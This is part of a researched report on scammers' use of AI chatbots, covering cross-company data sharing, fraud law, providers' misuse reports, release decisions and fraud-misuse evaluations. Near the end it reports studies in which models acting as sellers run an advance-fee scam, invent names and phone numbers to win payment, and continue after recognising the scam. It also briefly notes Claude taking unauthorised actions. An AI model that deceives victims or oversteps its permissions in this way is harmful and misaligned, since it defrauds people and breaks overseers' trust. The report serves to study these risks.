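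Privacy law hasn't prevented large-scale sharing in other fields. Lantern, a programme through which technology companies exchange signals about child sexual exploitation, has led to action against more than 350,000 accounts, web addresses and pieces of content, according to Tech Coalition's *Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025* (2026). Fraud is harder to recognise from a single file than child abuse material is, so companies would have to share more context and would make more mistakes. Still, Lantern suggests that the law may forbid less than some companies' lawyers fear.

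### A cybersecurity law that may not cover romance scams

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share "cyber threat indicators" with each other or the government under its rules. It also gives them an exemption from antitrust law. But the Act was written for attacks on computer systems, so it may not cover what fraud investigators need to share.

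The Act defines a threat as something that may harm the security of an information system or the data in it, and it excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms of use. A phishing kit such as COINBAIT, which steals passwords, probably qualifies because the Act covers methods of getting a user to unwittingly defeat a security control. The "Date Bait" scam probably doesn't, because the victims sent the money themselves and nobody broke into their bank accounts. A company that shared the scammers' Telegram names therefore could not count on the Act's protection.

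The Act's future is also in doubt. It has lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026), and only a stopgap keeps it in force, until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Business groups want Congress to put a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, says any long-term renewal must include a provision on speech, which has led to a deadlock (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Even a ten-year renewal would do little about romance scams unless Congress also widened the definition.

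Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act legally protects American financial institutions that register with the Treasury and tell each other about suspected money laundering, which can include laundering the proceeds of fraud. AI providers and social networks aren't financial institutions, so a bank can't use this protection to warn a company like OpenAI.

### Rivals, mistakes and leaks

Competition law is a concern whenever rivals agree on how to treat customers. If three AI providers shared a list of resellers and agreed to cut them off, a reseller on the list could argue that the real aim was to get rid of a cheaper seller. That might be partly true for some of the grey-market services described earlier. The usual safeguard is to share only facts and let each company decide separately how to respond. American competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat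 information was unlikely to raise concerns. This looks like the most manageable of the legal risks, provided nobody discusses prices or agrees on whom to ban.

A wrong accusation is a more serious problem, both for the company that makes it and for the person it names. If a provider wrongly tells a bank that someone is a scammer, that person may sue for defamation. Many courts give some protection to good-faith warnings to someone with a real interest in hearing them, but a company can't know beforehand whether it will win. The person may also have lost their chatbot, messaging and bank accounts in the same week because of a single error. If 1% of a shared list of 50,000 accounts were wrong, 500 people would be in this position.

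The remedy is for each recipient to treat a shared name as a lead and look for its own evidence, as Meta apparently did in the romance case. This works less well when companies copy each other's conclusions. Members of ThreatExchange, a sharing service that Meta runs, can mark a signal to show that they have also seen matching content or users, according to Meta's *Get Started with ThreatExchange*. If one company bans an account because of a tip and then adds its mark, a third company may think that two investigators independently reached the same conclusion.

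The accord's signatories want governments to solve this with "Good Samaritan" protection for companies that act in good faith against scams. The case for it is fair, since a company that stays silent currently risks less than one that gives a warning. But if a company can't be sued for a careless accusation, it has less reason to check it first. Governments could keep some of that incentive by protecting only companies that record their evidence, correct errors quickly and let people appeal.

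Companies also have their own secrets to protect. A detailed report of a fraud case may show a competitor how many accounts a provider missed, how its detection works, or which large customer's stolen key the scammers were using. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if members fear "regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage, or legal liability". Its agreement lets recipients use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes. This addresses misuse by rivals fairly well but does less to prevent embarrassment, which may be the stronger reason to stay silent, since a report that names a provider's model tends to produce headlines about the provider.

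Finally, every extra recipient makes it more likely that the operator will find out about the investigation. Even without a leak, if a messaging service bans a gang's accounts the day after receiving a tip, the gang may change its wallets before the police have traced them. Banks are more constrained, because American law forbids them to reveal that they have filed a suspicious activity report about a customer. Investigators can mark information to show how widely a recipient may pass it on, and can agree on a date to act together, as they did in May 2026. But waiting for that date, like delaying bans, lets the scam continue in the meantime.

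### When the records don't match

Even if their lawyers approve sharing data, two companies may have few identifiers in common. An AI provider may identify a user by an email address, WhatsApp by a phone number and a cryptocurrency exchange by an identity document. In the 2024 romance case, the scammers used Apple's "Hide My Email", which creates a different address for each service, so two companies comparing email addresses would have found no match.

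The details that two companies could match are often inside the user's conversation with the chatbot. In the August 2025 case, the text message that ChatGPT wrote contained a link to a WhatsApp chat, so OpenAI had a detail that WhatsApp could look up. But privacy law protects the content of conversations most. Aspen's comparison of exchanges covers seven types of data, including phone numbers, domains and account numbers, but not prompts.

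Even when two companies hold the same kind of identifier, such as phone numbers, neither will want to hand over its full list just to find out which entries they share. They may be tempted to hash the numbers first and compare the results. A hash function always turns the same number into the same string of characters, and nobody can run the function backwards to recover the number.

Hashing protects phone numbers poorly because there are so few of them. The American format allows at most about 6.4 billion, and one good graphics card can compute billions of common hashes per second. Whoever receives a list of hashed numbers can therefore hash every possible phone number in a few seconds and look up the ones on the list. Adding a secret word to each number before hashing would stop outsiders from doing this, but the company receiving the list still could, because it needs the same word for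 its hashes to match.

Private set intersection methods avoid this. Each company learns, at most, which entries the two lists share and how long the other list is. One version works because raising a number to two powers, one after the other, gives the same result in either order.

In this small example, an AI provider has phone numbers ending in 0111 and 0222 from banned accounts, and a messaging platform has numbers ending in 0222 and 0333. A public rule turns each phone number into a code. Each company raises codes to a secret power, 3 for the provider and 5 for the platform, then divides each result by 107 and keeps only the remainder.

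| Phone number | Held by | Code | After its holder's secret power | After both powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0111 | Provider | 10 | 37 | 39 |
| 0222 | Provider | 12 | 16 | 83 |
| 0222 | Platform | 12 | 57 | 83 |
| 0333 | Platform | 30 | 86 | 48 |

The provider sends 37 and 16 to the platform, which raises them to the power 5 and returns 39 and 83 in the same order. The platform also sends its own masked numbers, 57 and 86, in shuffled order. The provider raises these to the power 3 and gets 83 and 48. Both results include 83, and the provider knows that its own 83 came from 0222, so 0222 is the shared phone number. All the provider learns about the rest of the platform's list is that it has one other entry. The platform has seen two masked numbers that it can't read, and finds out about the match only if the provider tells it.

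With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret powers by trial and error. Real systems make that impractical by using numbers hundreds of digits long, or an equivalent calculation on a curve. Trying every phone number no longer works either, because the provider can't test a guess without the platform's secret power. It would have to submit all 6.4 billion guesses to the platform, which can refuse any list longer than, say, 10,000.

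The method for comparing lists finds only exact matches, so the companies must first agree on formatting, such as whether to write British phone numbers with +44 or 0. It also can't verify what either company puts on its list. A company could add the phone number of a journalist or a rival's customer to learn whether the other company had banned them. A match between two lists of banned accounts shows that both companies distrusted the same phone number, but someone still has to find out who was using it.

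### Can the law require companies to share?

Voluntary schemes depend on companies that would rather not share what they know. Some governments have started to require them to share more, beginning with the businesses that carry the scams or transfer the money.

Australia's parliament passed its Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. Businesses in sectors the government designates must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, and must report useful intelligence about them to the competition and consumer regulator, which can pass it to others. Fines can exceed A$50 million. The law also protects a business from liability for up to 28 days if it takes proportionate action, such as blocking a website, while it investigates a suspected scam. It therefore addresses two of the problems above, the lack of a penalty for staying silent and the risk of liability for a reasonable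 mistake.

The Australian government chose banks, telephone companies and three kinds of digital platform (social media, paid search advertising and direct messaging) as the first sectors its framework would cover. Google and Meta would come under the rules for those services. A company that only sells access to a model belongs to none of these groups, so the framework would not require it to tell anyone if it found Australian victims in its logs.

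Under the EU's new payment rules, on which negotiators reached a deal in November 2025, payment companies will have to share information about fraud with each other and refund customers whom a scammer deceived by posing as their bank. An online platform that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it can be liable to the bank that paid the refund. This liability gives banks a good reason to report scams to platforms, and platforms a good reason to act. It is unlikely to extend to a provider whose model translated the scammer's messages, because the provider neither moved the money nor displayed the content to the public.

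Extending such duties to AI providers under vague rules would encourage them to report anything that looked like flirting or investment advice. The regulator would then receive a large number of private conversations, few of them scams. The Frontier Model Forum adds that companies will say less in a sharing group if joining it can trigger a duty to report. The Forum's own members would be subject to that duty, but the concern is reasonable.

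A narrower duty would avoid most of this. Once a provider has concluded that a cluster of accounts is running a scam and has banned it, the provider could be required to report the wallets, websites and phone numbers it found, but not the chats. The provider would need protection for honest errors and permission to delay the report if the police asked for time. The burden would be modest for OpenAI, which already shares some of this information voluntarily, but a provider that now shares nothing would have to start. Australia's government could bring AI providers into its framework by designating them as a new sector, while the EU would probably need new legislation.

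## How much do the companies' published reports prove?

Much of the public evidence about scammers' use of chatbots comes from the companies that run the chatbots. Those companies choose which cases to publish, and outsiders can't inspect the logs behind them. One well-documented case is enough to prove that a type of scam exists. Researchers would need totals to work out how common it is or whether it is growing, and the companies have not published totals for fraud.

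### What the companies publish

OpenAI issued four collections of cases between February 2025 and February 2026, then began publishing posts on single subjects. It published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) in June, its account of the Poipet scam network in July, and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) in August. Anthropic and Google have each published several reports over the same period.

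| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports since 2025 | Four collections, then separate posts | March, August and November 2025; September 2026 | January and November 2025; February and May 2026 |
| Share about fraud | 6 of the 32 cases in the collections | One case in the September 2026 report, which covers seven kinds of misuse | Little consumer fraud; mostly state-backed hackers and malware |
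| Usual contents of a case | Who was behind it, what they did, what the model produced, and the impact | What the group did, how it used Claude, and how Anthropic responded | What the group asked Gemini for, and a note on "Mitigations" |
| Confidence wording | "Likely", "very likely", "highly likely" | "Suspected", "consistent with", "high confidence" | "High confidence" |
| Traces that others can search for | Some brand names and web addresses; partners get other indicators privately | Domains, a server address and app names in the 2026 fraud case | Names of malware and some of the prompts it sends |

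The figure of 6 in 32 depends on how OpenAI divided its material into chapters. The October 2025 collection put scam networks from three countries into one chapter but gave three groups of hackers a chapter each. OpenAI's February and June 2025 collections also had chapters on fraudulent job applicants, and counting those as fraud would bring the total to eight. Either figure measures how much OpenAI chose to write about fraud, which may be very different from fraud's share of misuse.

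The Microsoft and Meta cases described earlier are harder to compare with these because Microsoft's came out through a lawsuit and Meta's through company announcements, one of which also promoted new safety features.

The confidence words would be more useful with numbers. American intelligence agencies use a scale where "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. OpenAI called the Poipet network's Cambodian origin "very likely" without saying whether it uses the same scale. If it published numbers, outsiders could check them against cases that police later resolve.

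Anthropic's fraud case, the dating-app studio GTG-15001, is the easiest to follow up because Anthropic published three web domains, a proxy server's address, two app package names and ten brand names. A researcher could use these to look for more of the studio's apps, or to check that the known ones shared servers. But only Anthropic's records can confirm that Claude sent 2.36 million messages. For the Poipet network, OpenAI published no domains, wallets or phone numbers, so an outsider has nothing to search for.

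### Notable cases and missing totals

Anthropic calls its September 2026 cases the most "notable and novel" it has found and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". Its fraud case was a huge service on which Claude ran thousands of personas. In OpenAI's October 2025 collection, scammers mostly requested help with simple tasks such as translation. Both descriptions can be accurate. Neither company claims that most AI-enabled fraud is highly automated, though someone who read only Anthropic's description might conclude that it is.

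Case studies can't show whether fraud is growing, and a total for bans wouldn't be enough to show it either. Suppose 1,000 fraud groups use a provider's models, and the provider catches and bans 200 of them. If it bans 400 the next year, the number of groups may have doubled, or the provider may have caught more of the same 1,000. Anthropic's totals for banned accounts also don't separate fraud from other offences.

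Figures for victims and losses are also weak. OpenAI introduces "Date Bait" as a scam "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but when discussing its impact, says only that the scammers may have been interacting with hundreds of targets at a time. These are different claims, because many targets never pay. OpenAI had little evidence beyond the scammers' own unverified figures.

Such figures can be inflated, as OpenAI found in another case. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes Russian propagandists who used ChatGPT mainly to write progress reports for an unknown superior. The propagandists took credit for events they had nothing to do with, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But OpenAI found stories in the Peruvian and Polish press that matched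 their claim to have emailed schools in Lima, posing as the local education authority, to request events about Ukraine that mentioned a controversial nationalist.

It could check those claims because successful propaganda is public, whereas a provider usually can't see whether a victim has paid a scammer.

### Grades for propaganda but not for scams

OpenAI grades influence operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far content spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it. The Russian operation was the first OpenAI had placed in Category 5. An Iranian operation in the same report got a Category 4 rating for placing almost 100 articles under fake bylines, and a Category 2 rating for social media comments that drew little response.

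A published grade is specific enough for outsiders to challenge. In October 2024, OpenAI put "Stop News", a Russian operation that posed as news outlets, in Category 3, largely because it seemed to have formed partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM, the French agency, and other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had apparently exploited flaws in the websites to add content without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI (2025) then lowered its grade.

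OpenAI has not graded its scam cases this way. It says the "fragmentary nature of the evidence" makes scams hard to compare reliably. That is a fair reason not to grade them by money lost, which a provider can rarely see. But OpenAI could still grade them by what it can see in its logs, such as how many targets' messages the scammers pasted in and whether the replies were automated.

### Three countries and a three-to-one ratio

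OpenAI's October 2025 chapter on scams covers three months of bans on networks that likely came from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Groups in Cambodia and Nigeria posed as investment firms, and one operation, very likely Nigerian, asked ChatGPT how to use advertisements to reach wealthy people in Latin America. A scam centre in Myanmar also used ChatGPT to organise schedules, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage its accounts. Some users there asked about the criminal penalties for online scams.

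The best-supported finding concerns a Cambodian group that happened to text an OpenAI investigator. The group invited people to join WhatsApp chats where about half a dozen accounts discussed investments. One account posed as an expert, and the others posed as investors with varying confidence. The investigator received these messages, and OpenAI found that the scammers had translated the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block. OpenAI therefore knew both what had gone through its model and what a target would see.

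The rest of the chapter has less support. OpenAI doesn't explain why it attributes networks to Myanmar or Nigeria, and it gives no totals for networks, accounts or victims. It also reports that all the scam operations it banned that year used AI mainly to make existing kinds of scam faster or larger. This finding is useful, but it covers only the scams OpenAI caught.

In the same chapter, OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. OpenAI doesn't say whether it counted messages, conversations or people, which period the estimate covers, or how it told the two uses apart. OpenAI also published the chapter as a separate web page, which doesn't explain the estimate any further.

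"Up to" makes three the maximum, so the estimate is consistent with a ratio of two, or even less than one. Yet the full headline of MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* ends with the unqualified claim that ChatGPT "Flags More Scams Than It Fuels".

The estimate also implies a minimum for how often scammers use ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not publish. The company says people use ChatGPT to identify scams "millions of times a month", which means at least two million. If there are at most three of these checks for each use by a scammer, and OpenAI counted both in the same way, scammers use ChatGPT at least about 670,000 times a month.

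Checks are much easier to recognise than scams, because someone who asks whether a text message is a scam has stated their purpose, while a scammer who asks for a translation looks like any other customer. Suppose OpenAI recognised three million checks and one million uses by scammers. If it missed half of the scammers' uses, the true number would be two million, and the ratio of checks to scammers' uses would fall from 3 to 1.5. If it missed three-quarters, scammers' uses would outnumber the checks.

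Even an exact ratio would not measure how much harm ChatGPT prevents. A gang can send one AI-written text to thousands of phones, while a check usually helps one person, who was already suspicious enough to ask and may already have paid. OpenAI also makes the more modest and more convincing observation that, for every scam operation in the chapter, it found people whom ChatGPT had helped to recognize that scam.

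### What a study of 832 banned accounts adds

Anthropic has published an aggregate study of hackers that could be a model for studies of fraud. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It summarises what each account did and matches the actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, which gives 13,873 observations.

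They found that 560 of the accounts, or 67%, had used AI to develop malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, had used it for lateral movement, spreading from one machine to others inside a network. A similar study of fraud could show what share of banned scammers used AI only to translate messages, and what share used it to forge documents or run chatbots. At present, readers have to guess these shares from a few case studies.

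The researchers also scored each account's risk out of 100, with up to 35 points for the attacker's intent, skill and methods, up to 35 for how much the model could help, and up to 30 for actual or potential harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as evidence that attackers are doing more dangerous things with AI, though they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

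Selection could also explain some of the rise. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, confirms that the 832 were only the banned accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment. Neither the summary nor the study gives the number left out. Suppose the first half of the year supplied 400 accounts, of which 134 were at medium risk or above. If the second half had the same number at medium risk or above, but only 105 low-risk accounts because investigators were spending less time on minor cases, the share would rise from about 33% to 56% even though the number of dangerous attackers hadn't grown. For the same reason, the sample can't support the researchers' statement that the number of attackers using AI is growing.

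Another possible weakness is that Claude itself graded the attackers' technical skill, but when the researchers removed that part of the score, the order of the accounts hardly changed.

The study is still much more useful than the three-to-one estimate because the researchers explain how they chose and scored the accounts, so readers can see where the method might go wrong.

### What outsiders have been able to check

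Other organisations have confirmed parts of some cases. The FBI warned the public in August 2025 about the recovery scam that OpenAI later called "False Witness", and at least one law firm that the scammers impersonated also issued an alert. These warnings are good evidence that the scam was real, but they don't show that its operators used ChatGPT.

A hacking case in the October 2025 collection has a far stronger link than a shared language or time zone. Security companies had been tracking a group that sent phishing emails, and at least one of those emails reportedly came from the same address used to register a ChatGPT account that OpenAI banned.

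Journalists can check influence campaigns more easily than romance scams. OpenAI's August 2026 case concerned a Russian operation promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community based in Israel. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that researchers say the institute falsely claimed them as affiliates. To check a romance scam, a reporter would need to find a victim, a former worker or a leaked file.

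Gressel and colleagues' interviews with compound workers and the files leaked to the Associated Press and FRONTLINE both indicate that scam centres routinely use ChatGPT, which supports the general picture in the companies' reports on fraud. But neither verifies OpenAI's figures for any particular network. No outsider seems to have shown that a published fraud case was wrong, but this is only mildly reassuring because outsiders have so little to check.

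The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) compares what the companies disclose. For Anthropic, it lists a comprehensive misuse report and a page with totals for bans and appeals. Such a comparison can show which company publishes more, but not whether that company's findings are correct.

Published reports also can't reveal the cases a company leaves out. After several AI companies disclosed hacking failures of their own, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) wrote that the public "has no way to know what it isn't being told". The same applies to fraud. If a provider found a large scam on its service, banned the accounts and stayed silent, the victims might never learn that its model had been involved.

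Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* views the companies' reports more favourably. It argues that too many organisations treat them as background noise when they could use them to educate boards and improve detection. This is reasonable, because a warning can be useful without being representative. For example, a bank can teach its staff to recognise fake law firms without knowing how many there are.

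### What companies could publish without helping scammers

Companies have good reasons to withhold some of their evidence. OpenAI redacted details from the "Date Bait" status report, which listed victims' identities. Anthropic told only Apple and Google exactly how the dating apps had passed review, and other studios might well have copied the method if Anthropic had published it. Published indicators could also alert a gang to an investigation, and the scammers who removed long dashes from their messages seem to have been following public discussion of detection.

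These reasons don't apply to everything the reports leave out. A provider could publish how many scam networks it banned each year, what it means by "very likely" and how it calculated a ratio without exposing a victim or an investigation. The totals might embarrass the provider, but that is a much weaker reason to keep them secret.

A common format would make gaps like these easier to see. One such standard, STREAM, already exists for reports on tests of whether AI models could help people misuse chemistry or biology. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses it to identify what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each included in their model reports or left out. A version for fraud could require companies to report the number of networks and accounts banned, the source of every figure for victims or losses, and corrections to earlier reports.

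It should also require companies to record how they found each network, which would allow a rough estimate of how many they miss. Suppose a provider's own systems find 60 scam networks in a year, and tips from messaging services identify 40, with 24 on both lists. The provider's systems caught 24 of the 40 networks in the tips, or 60%. If they caught the same share of all networks, there were about 100 in total. The two lists together cover 76, so about 24 escaped both. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. For scams, the estimated total would probably be too low, because careless gangs are more likely to end up on both lists.

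A company could still fill in the form wrongly, so someone independent would have to check it against the logs. Financial auditors already examine confidential records and publish only their conclusions. If an auditor drew 300 scam bans at random and found that six were mistakes, the estimated error rate would be 2%, with a plausible range of roughly 1% to 4%. This would be much better evidence of how often bans are mistaken than the number of successful appeals.

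Finding the scams that a provider missed would be harder. If one conversation in 10,000 was part of a scam, an auditor would have to read about 10,000 private conversations to find one. The auditor could instead concentrate on accounts that the provider's classifiers had almost flagged. This would expose fewer innocent people, but would probably miss any scam unlike those the provider already knew about.

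## Does knowing which model was used change how models are released?

A provider that learns scammers are using its model can ban their accounts and leave the model as it is. It could also delay its next model, retrain the current one, add filters, or restrict who may use it. In the public record, providers have responded to fraud almost entirely with bans. AI companies made most of the other changes during 2026, but for other reasons, mainly hacking, biological weapons and the copying of their models.

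| Decision | Known case that followed from a fraud finding | Known case with another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Delay or withhold a model | None | Anthropic kept its Mythos models from the public, partly because of hacking |
| Change how a model behaves | None | Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes copying it less useful |
| Add filters | None that a provider has described | Filters against model copying and dangerous biology |
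| Restrict access | None that a provider has put down to fraud | Identity checks on accounts that seem to resell Claude |
| Ban accounts, with no announced change to the model | "Date Bait", the Poipet network, GTG-15001 | Most published misuse cases |

Anthropic says it used lessons from every case in its September 2026 report, including the fraud cases, to strengthen its safeguards, but that statement is too general to count as a documented change. For the dating-app studio GTG-15001, the specific steps it lists are bans and warnings to other companies. Anthropic is much more specific about model copying. It strengthened the classifiers that detect copying when it launched its Fable 5 model, and with Fable 5.1 it stopped new API customers from editing the messages that come before Claude's reasoning, a common trick for extracting that reasoning.

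A provider's own logs usually identify the model reliably enough to inform a release decision, though a guess from writing style would be poor grounds for holding a model back. Deciding what to change is harder. No single exchange showed GTG-15001's fraud, so training Claude to refuse that kind of conversation would also have broken honest companion apps.

### Reasons for holding a model back

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described two separate delays. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its alignment and the security of its weights, the files that make up a trained model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had recently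 paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable ones.

The passage Johnson quotes doesn't name a type of misuse, but elsewhere the same essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), gives cyberattacks and biological weapons as examples. His previous essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), links to Anthropic's September threat report as evidence of "cyberattacks and bioterrorism", although that report also has a section on fraud. Better classifiers might catch some scams too, but fraud was probably a minor reason for the pause, if it was one at all.

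Earlier delays had similar causes. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic revealed Mythos in April but kept it from the public, partly because it was extremely good at getting around cybersecurity defences. Fable 5, a version with safeguards, came out in June. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Fable might pose national security risks too if people could easily bypass those safeguards. The US government restricted Fable 5 after its release. A week before the release, President Trump had signed an order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before public release, with national security bodies sharing the testing. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also halted some training after Claude took unauthorised actions.

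AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers that could make them hold a model back. Three from 2025, by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had no category for fraud. OpenAI's April framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI dealt with persuasion, the ability closest to fraud, through usage rules and misuse investigations instead. Anthropic's policy had thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research. Google DeepMind's September framework came closest to covering scams. It included "harmful manipulation", but only where the harm would be severe in scale.

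Companies revise these frameworks often, so the 2025 lists may be out of date. According to The Next Web, in February 2026 Anthropic gave up its pledge never to train a model without adequate safety measures already in place, and promised only to match its competitors' efforts.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) ban "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation", and anyone who breaks the rules may lose access. This gives OpenAI a reason to close an account after a model is released, but doesn't affect whether the model is released.

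Treating fraud this way is defensible, because holding back a model denies it to every honest customer, while a scammer who needs a translator has plenty of alternatives. A biological attack could also kill many people before anyone could ban the attacker. But scams cost Americans billions of dollars a year, mostly through losses that are each small next to a catastrophe, so a threshold designed for single disasters excludes that harm however large the total.

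Fraud findings also usually arrive too late to affect the release of the model involved, so they can only influence how the provider runs that model or what it does with the next one. Anthropic measured GTG-15001's activity in April 2026 and published the case in September, by which time it had released Fable 5. The developer of an open-weight model has the most reason to get the release decision right, because it can't take back downloaded copies, but without logs it learns the least from experience.

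### Restrictions on who may use a model

Anthropic's systems can require proof of identity when an account appears to resell Claude or to operate from a country where the company doesn't sell it, such as China, Russia or Iran. Anthropic bans accounts that fail the check. The company presents the check as a defence against model copying, but it could also obstruct fraud, since GTG-15001 reached Claude from China through resellers.

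Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required any service that gives other people direct access to its models to get its approval first. Applications that only use a model to power their own features are exempt. The rule should make it easier to close an unapproved relay, because OpenAI no longer has to show what the relay's customers were doing. It would help less against a dating app like GTG-15001's, which would probably be exempt and would be breaking only the rule against fraud.

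The approval rule partly revives an older approach. OpenAI required developers to register their applications until November 2022, when it decided to rely on monitoring instead. OpenAI doesn't mention fraud in its summary of the latest changes. In the same update, it clarified the ban on using its models to train rival ones, so it may well have been more concerned about copying than fraud.

OpenAI has also reportedly limited how many paid accounts can share a device or payment card. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a Chinese news report, dates the change to about 2 November and says it affects the Go, Plus and Pro plans. *ChatGPT-Gerätelimits* (2026), an article by the German IT consultancy ctsd, says the limits are meant to stop people from combining several cheap subscriptions instead of buying a more expensive one, and that OpenAI has not disclosed them. OpenAI's usage policies don't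 mention them either. A scam compound that runs many paid accounts on a few computers would have to buy more devices or find more cards. A compound that uses free accounts would be unaffected if the limits cover only paid plans, as reported.

A wave of account closures followed on 8 November. Users, including some who paid $200 a month, complained on Reddit and Chinese developer forums that they had lost their accounts without warning. 每日经济新闻's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026) reports that OpenAI's support staff directed them to the appeals process without giving a reason, and that the company published no total. Many of the complaints that 机器之心 collected came from people who had resold free credits, shared subscriptions or bought them through low-price countries, but others said they had done none of this. The leading theories were a crackdown on resale and copying, the new device limits,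 and the coming policy change. None of these theories involved scams, so the closures are poor evidence that fraud findings changed anyone's access.

### Will a model commit fraud when someone asks?

If some models refuse to help with fraud and others agree, a provider's choices before release could make a difference. Two studies from 2026 tested this in very different ways.

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) reports how the UK's AI Security Institute tested 14 models as advisers to a would-be criminal. The researchers wrote sequences of 12 questions about romance scams, identity theft and impersonating a company's chief executive. Each sequence ran from planning the crime to finding more victims. One version stated the criminal purpose, and another gave an innocent reason for asking, such as preparing a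 talk on security. Police and policy experts checked the scenarios and helped to write the marking scheme. GPT-4.1 graded 20,088 answers on a scale from 1 (a refusal) to 6 (a tool that could carry out the task with minimal human direction).

Of the answers, 88.5% scored 1 or 2 for usability, meaning the model refused or gave only generic information. Only 5.6% scored 4 or more, which required material a criminal could use immediately. Among "uncensored" models, which had been retrained to remove their safeguards, 22.5% of answers scored that high. Models gave more help when the request included an excuse than when it was openly malicious. The choice of model affected the scores more than the wording of the questions, the type of fraud or the criminal's supposed skills.

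That last result is a good reason to care which model a scammer uses. But the study tested requests for criminal know-how, which an organised gang already has in its playbooks. A model that won't plan a romance scam may still translate the messages, as ChatGPT has done for several gangs. Mai and colleagues published the study in February 2026, so it also predates the strongest models now on sale.

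In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), Megan Squire, a researcher at the security company F-Secure, had ten models play a scammer. The scammer offers free patio furniture online and asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance, or half if the buyer objects. The instructions told the seller to discourage people from collecting the furniture themselves, but never used the word "scam". A second copy of the same model played the buyer, with one of four personalities from credulous to guarded. Each model had 30 conversations with each type of buyer, for 1,200 in total.

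The buyer paid in advance in 737 of them, or 61%. Running both sides cost about 2.5 cents per payment.

| Model playing the seller | Buyer paid (of 120) | Guarded buyer paid (of 30) | Most common result otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 104 | 15 | Buyer left |
| GLM-5.3 | 102 | 12 | Seller accepted payment on delivery |
| Kimi K3 | 99 | 19 | Seller refused the job |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 92 | 3 | Buyer left |
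| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 90 | 0 | Seller accepted payment on delivery |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 89 | 1 | Buyer left |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78 | 0 | Seller accepted payment on delivery |
| Muse Spark Open | 58 | 0 | Seller warned the buyer |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 | 0 | Seller accepted payment on delivery |
| Grok 4.7 | 0 | 0 | Seller refused the job |

The guarded buyer wanted evidence of dealing with a real person who could be found. Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM often responded by inventing names or phone numbers. Kimi gave this buyer a made-up number in 16 conversations and got paid in all 16.

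Where Squire could read a model's reasoning, many sellers recognised that the arrangement might be a scam. Among sellers that went ahead with the job, the buyer paid in 48% of conversations where the seller had recognised this, compared with 85% of those where its readable reasoning showed no sign of it. Claude Sonnet recognised the possible scam in 105 conversations and took the money in 65 of them. In one, it reasoned that the arrangement seemed legitimate because it intended to deliver the furniture.

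The 61% does not estimate how many real people would pay, because Squire's instructions made every buyer want the furniture and be willing to pay for delivery, and told the buyer that the conversation was a simulation. Each model played both buyer and seller, so a low score could reflect a suspicious buyer as well as an honest seller. A model might also have taken the instructions for a pushy but genuine delivery job, which would make its compliance less alarming. Still, the experiment shows that many current models will follow a scam script without any trick to get around their safeguards.

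It also shows why counting refusals can mislead. Opus refused the job or warned the buyer in only seven conversations, but in 88 it agreed to be paid on delivery, which protected the buyer just as well. FraudBench, another test from November 2026, would probably miss some of this behaviour because, as Squire explains, it scores the model's response in single exchanges and doesn't follow what happens to a victim.

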